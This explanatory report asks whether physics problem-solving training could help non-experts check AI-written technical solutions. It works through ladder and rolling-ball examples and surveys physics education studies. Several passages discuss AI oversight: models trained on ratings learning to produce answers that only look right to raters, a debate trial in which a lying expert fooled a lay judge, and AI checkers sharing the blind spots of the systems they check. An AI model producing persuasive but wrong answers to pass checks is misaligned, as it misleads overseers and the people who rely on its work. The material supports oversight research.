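# Can Training in Physics Problem-Solving Skills Make People Better at Checking AI-Generated Technical Solutions?

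## What the question asks and how checking is measured

AI systems write complete solutions to physics and engineering problems, and many of the people who must decide whether to use those solutions could not have written them. Researchers in physics education have found that beginners solve problems better when a course explicitly teaches them to represent a problem, look for the relationships that govern it and check the result. This report asks whether the same teaching would also help people judge an AI system's solution in a subject they know only slightly. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

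Suppose a person who last studied physics at school asks an AI system how steeply a ladder must lean against a smooth wall to avoid sliding on a floor with known friction. The reply is a page of mechanics with equations for the forces on the ladder and their torques (turning effects), followed by a formula for the smallest safe angle. The person remembers forces, has only a faint idea of torque and could not derive the formula. They must decide whether to accept the answer before somebody climbs the ladder.

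A person can judge the solution by its tidy layout, seemingly fluent algebra and confident tone. They can also check the physics without solving the problem. For example, they can draw the ladder, mark every force on it and compare the drawing with the forces in the equations, or ask which forces must balance for the ladder to stay still. Another check is to test the formula in an extreme case. A leaning ladder on a frictionless floor slides at any angle, so the smallest safe angle should approach 90 degrees as the friction goes to zero, and a formula that gives anything else is wrong.

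### Process skills and domain knowledge

Drawing the ladder and testing the formula at an extreme are process skills, or ways of working on a problem. Solving a problem also takes domain knowledge, meaning the facts, laws, definitions and mathematical techniques of a particular subject, such as the rule that the torques on a body at rest add up to zero. Process-skill training explicitly teaches the working steps, with practice and feedback, rather than only showing students solved problems. An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct, and a non-expert is an overseer who could not reliably solve the problem alone. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the problem as well as the person. A chemist reading a page of orbital mechanics may be a non-expert, and so may a physicist working far from their own specialty.

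Courses divide problem-solving in different ways. *Cooperative Problem Solving in Physics* (Heller and Heller, 2010), a University of Minnesota manual, divides it into five steps: recognise the problem, describe it in terms of the field, plan a solution, execute the plan and evaluate the solution. Each step has a plain question, and the last is "Can this be true?" Three skills matter most for an overseer, who receives the plan and its execution ready-made.

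- Representing the problem means restating it as a diagram, as a list of known and unknown quantities, or as a description in the subject's own concepts.
- Seeking relationships means asking which laws and constraints connect the quantities before doing any calculation.
- Checking the answer means testing the result against something independent of the derivation. A unit check tests whether both sides of an equation have the same physical dimensions. A limiting case is an extreme value of a quantity, like the frictionless floor, for which the right answer is already known.

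*Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches* (2016) reviews earlier research showing that novices typically look for an equation first and plug in numbers until they get an answer, while experts more often go back over their earlier steps and revise their choices. Reflecting on a finished solution, the skill closest to oversight, also seems to get the least practice. *Problem Solving and Learning* (2016) describes it as among the most neglected phases of problem solving, since students who have an answer usually move on to the next problem. Besides catching mistakes, this reflection is meant to help students work out why a principle applied, so that they can recognise the next case where it does. A course could teach students to recognise such cases and still leave them poor at finding someone else's errors.

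Skill and knowledge are hard to separate, and the answer to this question depends on where the line between them falls. A rubric by Docktor and Heller, described in the same study of teaching assistants, scores students on organising the information in a problem, selecting physics principles, applying them to the specific conditions, using mathematics and reasoning in an organised way. Organising the information takes little physics. Selecting a principle takes more, because nobody can select a principle they have never encountered. In the ladder case, the habit of asking "what has to balance here?" leads a person with school physics to the forces, but to the torques only if they know that torques exist. So non-experts may be able to use some process skills in almost any subject, but others only after they have learned enough of the subject.

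### Why the question arises in AI oversight

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, which steer the model towards outputs that raters like. If the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the model learns to produce answers that look right to them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about research tasks that are hard to supervise, arguing that human approval does not indicate correctness there. The same weakness matters after training, whenever a person has to approve an answer before someone acts on it.

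The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. A paper on its site, *AI alignment is a human problem* by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision: "expertise-limited verification", biased judgement, contested values, limited attention and limited counterfactual reasoning. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that in many domains the people who give feedback can no longer evaluate whether outputs are correct. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a page of AISI's research agenda, includes cost and time as well as expertise among the limits on human evaluation. The difference matters for training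 because people who have the expertise but lack time need faster checks, while people who lack expertise need checks that don't depend on it.

Most proposed remedies change the conditions under which a person judges AI output. An AI assistant may help the rater, or, in a scheme called debate, two AI systems may argue opposite sides while a person decides who won. Process-skill training would instead change the judge's own skills. The idea goes back at least to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), an essay written by two researchers then at OpenAI to recruit psychologists and other social scientists. They focused on debate and recognised that its success depends on the human judge. They wanted experiments to test whether practice, peer review, debiasing or formal training such as argument mapping can make people better judges, and whether judging ability carries over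 from one domain to another. They stressed that this ability is distinct from knowledge, writing that expertise often fails to generalise across domains but that skill in evaluating arguments might.

They were hopeful because a strong enough judge can follow an argument they could never have thought of, and test whether it is consistent with itself and with facts they can check. This is close to what the person with the ladder does. They also suspected, though they called it only an intuition, that debate would help judges above some level of ability and amplify the mistakes of judges below it. If this is roughly right, a modest gain from training could matter a great deal for people just below that level and hardly at all for people far below it.

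One of Irving and Askell's informal trials shows how judging can fail before any checking begins. Two experts, one of them lying, debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a lay judge. The judge misunderstood the question and so believed the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In a later debate on another question, judges could ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side. Two informal debates prove little, but the first judge failed at representation, the skill that physics courses put at the start.

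Since then, teaching judges has received less attention than helping them. AISI's *Cognitive Science* page, part of the agenda for a research funding programme called the Alignment Project, lists eight example questions about systematic error by human raters. In all of them, the model is assumed to know more about the task than the raters do. Researchers might weight verdicts by the raters' confidence, pool the verdicts of several raters, let raters talk before they decide, or give them more time. They might also study whether surface features reveal which answers to trust, whether raters gain from questioning the model, how best to use weaker AI assistants, and whether people can tell who is right when one copy of a model criticises another. None of the eight is about teaching raters a method of checking. The nearest is a sub-question about whether people can learn how much time a choice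 deserves. AISI offers the list as examples, so the omission does not mean that it considered such teaching and rejected it.

### Measuring how well someone checks

An overseer can err by accepting a wrong solution or by rejecting a correct one. Two rates distinguish these errors, which a single score cannot do. The detection rate is the share of wrong solutions the overseer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions the overseer rejects.

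Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 AI solutions, of which 50 (5%) are wrong, and rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. That removes 30 wrong solutions and 190 correct ones. Of the 780 accepted solutions, 20 are wrong, so checking has nearly halved the error rate, from 5% to 2.6%. Yet only 790 of the 1,000 verdicts (79%) are right, while accepting every solution without checking would have been right 95% of the time.

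Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Compared with accepting everything, the overseer catches 30 errors but needlessly rejects 190 correct solutions, a little over six for each error caught. That is worthwhile if a rejection only means asking the AI system to try again and a missed error means that a ladder slips, but it may not be if every rejection makes an engineer redo a day's work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) concludes that, in general, a tendency to accept an AI system's advice improves the accuracy of people's final decisions when the system is more accurate than they are. Measured by plain accuracy, a non-expert who oversees a strong system therefore does better by giving up on oversight.

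Signal detection theory separates a person's skill from their strictness. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as spotting a faint light, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for people who watch over AI. In the theory, each solution leaves the overseer with some impression of how wrong it seems. Wrong solutions seem worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer rejects whatever lies beyond some threshold. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong solutions from right ones, apart from any general tendency to accept or reject. The usual measure is

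d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If impressions of wrong and correct solutions follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A person who rejects at random has a d′ of zero at any level of strictness. The overseer in the example has z(60%) = 0.25 and z(20%) = −0.84, which makes d′ about 1.1.

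Suppose training raises this overseer's detection rate from 60% to 75%. Whether the overseer has become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones also depends on the false rejection rate. If that rate has stayed at 20%, d′ has risen from about 1.1 to about 1.5, and the overseer has improved. If it has risen to 35%, d′ is still about 1.1. The overseer has only become more suspicious, and an instruction to be stricter might have had the same effect without any course.

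| Overseer | Rejects wrong | Rejects correct | d′ | Errors among accepted | Right verdicts if 5% are wrong | Right verdicts if half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | – | 5.0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 2.6% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained, more discerning | 75% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.6% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| Trained, more suspicious | 75% | 35% | 1.1 | 2.0% | 65.5% | 70.0% |

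The two columns of right verdicts show how much accuracy depends on the share of solutions that are wrong. When only 5% are wrong, a real gain in sensitivity raises accuracy by less than one point, because nearly all the verdicts concern correct solutions. When half are wrong, the same gain raises accuracy by 7.5 points, and the suspicious overseer is exactly as accurate as the untrained one. Accuracy in a balanced experiment is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in work where errors are rare. AISI also notes that human auditors struggle to stay attentive when nearly all the material they review is fine.

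In the table, more suspicion reduces the errors among accepted solutions from 2.6% to 2.0%, but it adds 19 needless rejections for each further error caught. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a rule for the best threshold. Under this rule, a checker rejects a solution when the evidence favours "wrong" over "correct" by more than the odds that a solution is correct, multiplied by the stakes in judging correct solutions and divided by the stakes in judging wrong ones. If 5% of solutions are wrong and the stakes are equal, the evidence must favour "wrong" by more than 19 to 1. Few checks by a non-expert provide evidence that strong, though a failed unit check comes close. Much weaker evidence is enough when a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection.

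A test of checking has to include correct solutions, ideally some that look odd, because, as Peh and colleagues observe, scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion. Small tests also need a correction, because a person who rejects all of ten wrong solutions has a detection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction is to add one half to the number of rejections and one to the number of solutions, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

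Few studies of AI oversight report both rates, but *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge of teaching videos, does. Its experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the AI's output and objected to 10% of the correct output. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, the same as the untrained overseer above with a more lenient threshold. Judging teaching videos is far from physics, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts catch most errors. Experts' thresholds may also depend on the design of the AI system. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two designs for AI assistance and found that the design could change how people, including domain experts, weighed evidence even when their overall performance looked the same.

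### What a "yes" would require

For process-skill training to make non-experts better overseers of AI solutions, four claims have to hold together:

1. The training improves how people solve problems.
2. It also improves how they check a solution that someone else has written.
3. The gain survives when the person knows little of the subject.
4. The gain applies to the errors that AI systems actually make.

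The claim about solving has the most direct support. *How students blend conceptual and formal mathematical reasoning in solving physics problems* (2011) summarises earlier work in which teachers taught explicit procedures and enforced them through grading. Their students drew more and better physical representations and got more answers right than students who received traditional instruction.

Solving and checking are different tasks, and people do not switch easily between them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) asked people with backgrounds in computer science and psychology to oversee an AI system that graded tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. This is a sound method for people who can do the task, but non-experts cannot use it, so training that helps mainly by making people better solvers may not help them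 oversee. Checking might also be easier than solving, as Irving and Askell hoped, because the steps are already written out and the reader only has to test them.

Transfer is the use of a skill on a task or subject other than the one on which a person learned it, and it becomes a problem when an overseer knows little about the subject. Students in a physics course learn physics while they learn to draw diagrams and test limits, and both may contribute to their better answers. An overseer who applies those skills to an unfamiliar subject lacks the subject knowledge that the students gained. Brief training in forecasting had lasting effects, which is encouraging, but only as an analogy.

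A student's errors and an AI system's may not look alike. Irving and Askell expected advanced systems to give plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are not obvious, and training on human feedback could favour exactly the errors that raters miss. Experimenters usually plant errors so that they know where the errors are, but planted errors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An overseer may also find a real discrepancy and still accept the answer because they believe the AI knows better. Someone who only half remembers torque has some reason to believe this, so a course that taught them to find discrepancies would also have to teach them when to trust what they had found.

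## Which errors a non-expert's checks can catch: an analysis with a worked example

A course in checking can only be as useful as the checks it teaches. A problem from introductory mechanics shows which errors those checks catch and which they miss. A solid ball starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a ramp, dropping a height h of 1.40 m. The acceleration due to gravity, g, is 9.80 m/s². How fast is the ball moving at the bottom?

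As the ball descends, gravity supplies energy equal to mgh, where m is the ball's mass. Part of this energy goes into travelling down the ramp (½mv², where v is the speed) and the rest into spinning (½Iω², where ω is the rate of turning). I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set a body spinning and is larger when the mass lies further from the axis. For a round body of radius R it equals cmR², where the number c depends only on how the mass is arranged. Pogo, in *Rolling Motion*, lists c as 2/5 for a solid sphere, 1/2 for a solid cylinder and 1 for a thin hoop. Rolling without slipping means that ω = v/R, so the energy equation becomes

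mgh = ½mv² + ½cmv²

and therefore

v = √(2gh/(1 + c)).

With c = 2/5, the speed is √(10gh/7), or 4.43 m/s. The mass and radius cancel. MacIsaac (1996) derives the speed the same way for balls, cylinders and hoops in *The Rolling Object Derby*.

Now suppose an AI system writes the solution. The overseer remembers conservation of energy from school but has never encountered moments of inertia.

### Comparing the solution with the problem

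*Strategies for Solving Problems*, a chapter of a mechanics textbook (Morin, 2007), advises students to begin by drawing a labelled diagram and writing down what they know and what they want to find. This helps them find a method. Someone checking an AI's solution already has a method, but can use the diagram as a second description of the problem to compare with the AI's.

Suppose the AI system writes mgh = ½mv² and concludes that the ball reaches √(2gh), or 5.24 m/s. The algebra is correct, but an overseer who has drawn the ball with one arrow for its travel and another for its spin will find no term for the spin in the equation. The same comparison exposes a misreading of the problem, such as taking 1.40 m as the length of the ramp, or a missing force in a problem like the ladder. It works only if the overseer has drawn the missing item and realises that it matters. A person who doesn't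 know that spinning takes energy could draw the arrow and still accept the equation.

Listing the relationships gives a further test. Morin's rule is that if there are three unknowns and only two facts, a fact is missing. Here v and ω are both unknown, and conservation of energy supplies only one equation. The second comes from the condition "without slipping". If the AI system never uses that condition, the overseer should ask why.

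A list of relationships can also rule out an answer that depends on the wrong things. The University of Maryland's *Units, limits, and symmetries*, a lecture for physics and astronomy students, considers two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ that orbit each other. Anyone can see, without knowing how orbits work, that a formula for their frequency containing 2m₁ + m₂ must be wrong, because swapping the labels on the bodies would change the answer.

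The same habit can lead an overseer to reject a correct solution. They may notice that the ball's mass doesn't appear in √(10gh/7) and feel sure that a heavy ball rolls faster. Checking units offers some protection against this mistake. Morin points out that a pendulum's frequency cannot depend on its mass, because no other quantity in the problem could cancel the kilograms, and the same is true of the ball's speed. But units can't rule out a dependence on the radius R. Because R is a length, like h, a formula could contain the ratio h/R and still have the right units, so only the physics shows that R drops out.

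### Testing the result

*Mathematical Sensemaking as Seeking Coherence between Calculations and Concepts* (Kuo, Hull and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard teaching procedure, in which students finish by asking whether the answer has a sensible sign, size and units, depends on each quantity as expected, and behaves properly in limiting cases. Morin stresses that such tests can show that an answer is wrong but never that it is right. Three wrong answers for the ball show how much these tests can catch.

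**√(10h/7)** fails the unit check, because h is in metres and the square root of a length cannot be a speed. The overseer can catch this only if they see the formula, because the number it produces, 1.41, looks like a reasonable speed once somebody has written "m/s" after it. This is one reason Morin tells students to solve problems in letters and put the numbers in last, and an overseer can ask an AI system to do the same.

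**√(20gh/7) = 6.26 m/s** has the right units. It also gives zero speed for zero height, but so does every multiple of √(gh), so that limiting case can't reveal a wrong coefficient. Comparing the ball with a block that slides down a frictionless ramp of the same height does reveal the error. The block doesn't spin, so all its energy goes into travel and it reaches √(2gh), or 5.24 m/s. The rolling ball splits its energy between travel and spin, so it must be slower. At 6.26 m/s it would have more energy than gravity supplied.

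The answer **√(gh) = 3.70 m/s** comes from using c = 1, the value for a hoop. It has the right units, gives zero for zero height, stays below the speed of the sliding block and looks plausible. To find the mistake, the overseer has to know the moment of inertia of a solid sphere or look it up. Someone who knew what moment of inertia means, but not the sphere's value, might become suspicious, because a hoop has all its mass at the rim and a solid ball doesn't. That would not help if the AI system had used the cylinder's value of 1/2, which gives 4.28 m/s, only 3% too low.

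MacIsaac's own page contains an error of this kind. He gives c as 3/5 for a hollow sphere, but the standard value for a thin shell is 2/3, which the tutoring company Varsity Tutors also gives. For a drop of 1.40 m, the error raises the calculated speed from 4.06 to 4.14 m/s. The units are right with either value, and so is his prediction that solid spheres beat disks, which beat shells, which beat hoops.

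A non-expert can test a solution further if it keeps c as a letter. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes the technique of imagining a quantity as extremely large, extremely small or equal to some special value. If all the mass sat at the centre of the ball, c would be zero and there would be nothing to spin, so the formula should give the sliding speed, and it does. A formula with 1 − c mistakenly in place of 1 + c would pass this test but give an infinite speed for a hoop, where c = 1. These tests check how c enters the formula, but they don't show its value for a solid ball.

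Sometimes the overseer doesn't need to know which value of c is correct. Someone building a barrier to stop the ball can design it for 5.24 m/s, and it will hold whichever value is right.

### How much knowledge each error takes

The errors can be put in order of the least knowledge that exposes them.

| Kind of error | Example with the ball | Least knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in copying or arithmetic | 4.43 m/s becomes 4.34 m/s | Arithmetic |
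| Wrong units | √(10h/7) | The units of each quantity |
| Impossible size | √(20gh/7) = 6.26 m/s | Conservation of energy, and the idea of comparing the ball with a sliding block |
| Missing effect | √(2gh) = 5.24 m/s | That spinning takes energy |
| Wrong fact | √(gh) = 3.70 m/s or √(4gh/3) = 4.28 m/s | The moment of inertia of a solid sphere |
| Wrong model | The real ball slips | When a ball rolls without slipping |

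An overseer can look up a wrong fact once they suspect it. A wrong model is harder to catch, because the solution may contain no false equation. Suppose the original question was about a real ramp, and the AI system assumed the ball would not slip. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, a solid ball starts to slip on slopes steeper than about 46 degrees. On a 60-degree slope, it would reach 4.76 m/s rather than the 4.43 m/s in the AI system's solution, yet that solution would still pass every check described so far.

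Even the checks near the top of the table require some knowledge. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sensemaking of physics equations* that judging an equation requires an expectation from outside the equation. For a unit check, the checker needs to know little, such as that a force must have units of force. For a limiting case, the checker must know what the system does at the limit and pick a limit worth trying. Their example of a poor choice is to make gravity infinitely strong in the formula for a body falling through air. The formula then gives an infinite final speed, which is plausible but reveals little. The 31 physicists they surveyed at one university rated limiting cases as harder for students than units (0.51 versus 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1).

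*Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013) reports interviews in which five students who had passed a university course in electrostatics had to decide which of three formulas could describe the electric potential (voltage) around a small object with a positive charge. The task resembles an overseer's because somebody else had written the formulas. All five students proposed checking the units, but four had trouble because they had forgotten the units of the constant ε₀. They could do the check after the interviewer showed them a way around this. All five also said that the potential should fall to zero far from the object, but only two added without a hint that it should fall in proportion to 1/r, where r is the distance. One of the formulas fell as 1/r², so it passed the weaker test and failed the stronger one.

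Five students are too few to support a general rate, but they knew far more physics than the overseer in the ball example. *Knowledge Structure and Problem Solving in Physics* (Reif and Heller, 1982) sets out general procedures for describing a problem, searching for a solution and assessing the result. The students' difficulty fits this account, because the procedures were meant to be used together with knowledge of the particular science, not in place of it.

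### Is checking easier than solving?

The hope that non-experts can oversee AI systems rests largely on the idea that checking takes less ability than solving. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, states that scalable oversight is viable only if verification is easier than generation. The gap is sometimes enormous. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

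In *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, Osano (2026) separates "bounded" checks from other checks. A bounded check confirms an answer with little work and without reconstructing it, as when a student substitutes a proposed solution back into its equation. Students can do this even if they could never have found the solution. No such test exists for deciding whether a model is the right one or whether a step in a proof is valid. Osano argues that these judgements take about as much skill as producing the solution, and often more, since avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting one.

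Students' exam solutions suggest that substituting an answer back into the problem can catch many errors where the problem allows it. *Upper-division student difficulties with Separation of Variables* (2015) looked at students' formulas for the voltage inside a region and counted how many contained an error that a given check would have revealed. In problems with rectangular regions, comparing the formula with the voltages stated at the edges would have revealed errors in 97 of 138 solutions (70%), while a unit check would have done so in 19 of 125 (15%). In problems with spheres, the figures were 119 of 382 (31%) for edge voltages, 27 of 157 (17%) for limiting cases and 39 of 315 (12%) for units. The problem gives the edge voltages, so the checker doesn't have to work out what to expect, although some conditions in the sphere problems were implicit and students often failed to state them.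 AI systems may make different errors from these students.

Substituting an answer back into its equation can catch an algebra mistake, but not a mistake in the equation itself. Suppose the ball has a mass of 1 kg, so that gravity supplies 13.72 joules. At the correct speed of 4.43 m/s, it has 9.80 joules of kinetic energy from its forward motion and 3.92 joules from its spin, which add up to 13.72. Using the hoop's moment of inertia by mistake gives a speed of 3.70 m/s and 6.86 joules of each kind of energy, which also add up to 13.72. Both answers therefore pass the check, although the second comes from the wrong equation.

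This is why a long derivation with one false premise is so hard to check. Every line after the premise may follow correctly from the line before, so the overseer must find the premise that matters among many lines and then judge whether it is true. Length also makes false rejections more likely. If an overseer wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps and rejects any solution that contains a step they object to, they will reject about 4% of correct two-step solutions and 55% of correct 40-step solutions.

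*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that as solutions grow longer, organising the checks eventually becomes more than a person can manage, even with tools, because someone still has to operate each tool, interpret its output and trust it. Experts in mathematics now face this problem too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes verification as the step that has become hard to keep up with, because AI systems can produce papers faster than people can referee them.

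Some evidence from AI models points the other way, though it is weaker than it seems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built from difficult mathematics, three models checked their own solutions step by step, and each generally judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have equal shares, because it would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly. Beating that baseline shows some ability to find errors, but not that finding them is easy. The models also had the same knowledge when checking as when solving, while a non-expert overseer knows less than the solver.

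So checking is easier than solving when the problem itself provides a way to test the answer. For the ball, checking is also easier once somebody has pointed to the error. An overseer who would never have questioned the moment of inertia can look it up in a minute if told to, so part of what they lack is knowing where to look.

### Why several passed checks can add little

The answer, 3.70 m/s, has the right units, looks plausible and is below the speed of a sliding block. The formula behind it gives zero speed for zero height and a higher speed for a greater height. An overseer who had run all five checks would probably feel confident, but none of the checks tests the value of c, so the answer would also pass a sixth check of the same kind.

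Even solving the problem by another method may not reveal a wrong value of c. A person can use forces instead of energy. Gravity pulls the ball along the ramp while friction holds it back and makes it spin, which gives an acceleration of g sin θ/(1 + c) on a ramp at angle θ. Over a ramp of length h/sin θ, this leads to v = √(2gh/(1 + c)), the same formula the energy method gives. Because both methods use the same c, anyone who puts in the hoop's value will get 3.70 m/s again. The agreement is good evidence that the mechanics is right, but it doesn't test the value of c.

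A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20% of solutions are wrong, that correct solutions always pass, and that each check alone catches 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks work independently, each new check catches 30% of the wrong solutions that remain. Suppose instead that 40% of the wrong solutions contain an error that no check can reveal, and that each check has a 50% chance of catching any of the others. Each check alone still catches 30% of the wrong solutions, but no combination of checks can catch more than 60%.

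| Checks passed | Chance of a wrong solution if the checks are independent | Chance of a wrong solution if all miss the same 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 9.1% |

If the checks share a blind spot, going from three to ten barely reduces the risk of accepting a wrong solution. An overseer who assumes the checks are independent will believe fewer than one in a hundred accepted solutions are wrong, when the true figure is about one in eleven. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar danger when AI systems check other AI systems. If the checker and the system that did the work fail in the same ways, measured oversight can look stable while real quality falls. An overseer who asks the same AI system to confirm the ball's moment of inertia runs this risk.

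Checks catch more errors together when they test different things. The University of Maryland lecture lists five formulas for how far a daredevil flies when fired from a cannon at speed v and angle θ, and eliminates four of them by their units. The lecture marks the remaining formula, (2v²/g) sin θ, as possibly correct, but it is also wrong. A daredevil fired straight up should land back at the cannon, but this formula gives its greatest distance at 90 degrees. The correct formula is also multiplied by cos θ, which has no units, so a unit check cannot detect that it is missing.

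For the ball, the most useful additional check would be to list every number in the solution that comes from neither the problem nor the algebra, and look each one up. Making the list takes little physics, and it would lead the overseer to the moment of inertia. But the source they use could be wrong. MacIsaac's page gives 3/5 instead of 2/3 for a thin hollow ball, so an overseer who checked a correct solution against it might reject the right answer.

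## Experiments on teaching problem-solving processes in physics

Beginners seldom think to compare a diagram with an equation or look up an unexplained number, though both are easy enough once somebody suggests them. Singh, Maries and colleagues (2023), in *Instructional Strategies that Foster Effective Problem-Solving*, explain that novices do not see the need to plan a solution, monitor its progress and evaluate the result, and that doing so takes up mental capacity they also need for the physics. Some students pick up these habits unaided, but most need explicit teaching. Since the 1970s, researchers have run experiments to test whether such teaching makes people better at solving problems, which is the first of the four claims on which the case for training overseers depends.

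### Describing a problem before solving it

The physicist Frederick Reif led some of the earliest work at the University of California, Berkeley. Reif, Larkin and Brackett (1976), in *Teaching general learning and problem-solving skills*, taught students how to study a new law or definition until they could use it, and a simple strategy for solving problems. The strategy, which came from the mathematician George Polya, was to understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back at the result. *Literature Review*, a chapter of Tom Foster's doctoral thesis at the University of Minnesota, describes the participants as a handful of students. After the teaching they drew more diagrams, planned more, used algebra more intelligently and made more progress even on problems they failed to finish. The trial shows that students can learn these habits, but it was too small to give a useful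 estimate of how much the habits help.

Larkin and Reif (1979), in *Understanding and Teaching Problem-Solving in Physics*, came closer to separating process skill from domain knowledge. According to Foster's review, ten university students who were about to study electric circuits first learned to use seven circuit principles competently. Five students, chosen at random, then learned to analyse a problem qualitatively before writing detailed equations. The other five had further training for the same amount of time. All ten then attempted three problems while thinking aloud. Together, the five students with the qualitative training solved 13 of a possible 15 problems, and the other five solved 7.

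Foster notes that the difference is not statistically significant. If the same ten scores were split at random into two groups of five, the gap would be at least this large about 8% of the time, so chance could explain it. The design still suits the question of oversight unusually well because both groups had learned the same physics and trained for the same time, so the main difference between them was how they worked. But all ten students had mastered every principle they needed, unlike a non-expert overseer.

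The clearest result from Berkeley concerns mechanics. Reif and Joan Heller found that students who had recently done well in a physics course still got about half of their solutions wrong because they described the motion or the forces incorrectly. Heller and Reif (1984), in *Prescribing Effective Human Problem-Solving Processes*, therefore wrote out a procedure for producing a good description. They did not try to copy experts, whose methods they did not assume to be the best possible. In outline, the procedure tells the solver to:

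1. decide which objects and which moments matter;
2. describe how each object moves, with a diagram;
3. identify everything that interacts with the object, and draw the resulting forces with their known properties;
4. check that the forces are consistent with the motion.

A person applying these steps to the ladder would note that it stays at rest and then look for everything that acts on it: gravity, the wall and the floor. If they forgot that the wall pushes on the ladder, nothing in their diagram would balance the friction from the floor. The fourth step would reveal the mistake, because the forces in the diagram would make the ladder accelerate towards the wall, when it is actually at rest.

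Heller and Reif paid 24 undergraduates who had earned at least a B− in their first term of physics and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group followed the full procedure, another followed a less explicit version similar to textbook hints, and the third worked without guidance. The researchers scored the students' descriptions of the motion, descriptions of the forces, equations and final answers. Reif, in *Scientific approaches to science education* (1986), reports that students using the full procedure described all the problems correctly and solved almost all of them. According to Foster, the full-procedure group did better than the unguided group on all four measures and better than the less explicit group on three. The unguided students did no better than they had on a pretest.

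Cutting the detail therefore made the procedure appreciably less useful. The experiment cannot show which detail mattered most, because it compared two whole procedures instead of removing one step at a time. But it suggests that telling people to draw a diagram and think about the forces may achieve much less than telling them exactly how to find the forces.

That finding is awkward for overseers who work across many subjects, because the more explicit a procedure is, the more subject knowledge it contains. Heller and Reif's procedure covers elementary mechanics, so someone checking a solution about voltages would need a different one. Reif believed that researchers could write such a procedure for any area, but these overseers would need many of them, each written by someone who knows the subject.

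The experimenters also controlled the conditions to make sure that students followed the steps. The result therefore shows what people can do under guidance, but not whether they would use the procedure on their own a month later. This limitation matters less for oversight than for education, because an organisation could supply a written procedure with every solution it asks people to check. However, Heller and Reif's students used the procedure to solve problems rather than check solutions, and they already knew the mechanics.

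### Using a strategy without being made to

Classroom studies provide more evidence of what students do over several months. Wright (*Explicitly Structured Physics Instruction*, 1984) developed a strategy over five terms of teaching, mainly at Tidewater Community College in Virginia, and later published it with Clayton Williams. The initials of its steps spell WISE.

- **What's happening:** identify the physical principles, draw a diagram, and list the known and unknown quantities with their units.
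- **Isolate the unknown:** choose an equation and solve it in symbols, going back to the principles for further equations if one is not enough.
- **Substitute:** put in the numbers and units.
- **Evaluate:** check the sign, size and units of the answer, and compare it with the diagram, intuition and existing knowledge.

Wright analysed the results of 83 students from the summer and autumn of 1983. He had no control group, so he compared students who used the strategy often with those who used it less. The 45 who used it on more than about 70% of their homework and tests finished with an average grade of 87%, and the rest averaged 75%.

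This gap is poor evidence that the strategy works. Wright usually gave marks for using the strategy as well as for the answer, so its users could earn higher grades without understanding more physics. Hard-working students were also more likely to use it. Final grades had a correlation of 0.51 with use of the strategy on homework and 0.69 with the share of homework completed, and those two measures had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Calculated from these figures, the correlation between strategy use and grades among students who completed equal amounts of homework is only about 0.11. The relationship remained after Wright adjusted for students' mathematics scores at the start of the course, but that adjustment does not account for diligence, and he acknowledged that the successful users may already have been good at solving problems.

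His comparison of dropout rates is more persuasive, because the same teacher taught both sets of students. In the three terms with the programme, 86% of students who took the first test passed the course, compared with 70% over ten earlier terms. The programme also included sheets for studying each formula and sessions in which students solved problems in pairs while thinking aloud, so the improvement cannot be credited to the strategy alone. A first attempt in 1982, with a longer strategy and without several of the later features, retained only 69%, and students complained that learning the strategy left them no time to learn the physics.

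At the end of the course, 93% of the students said they would use the strategy even if nobody required it, but Wright reports that most also said they would not have tried it without the requirement. Even with the requirement, students used it on only 63% of their homework and 71% of their tests. An overseer at work may have nobody marking their diagrams, and a method that takes time is easy to skip when an answer already looks right.

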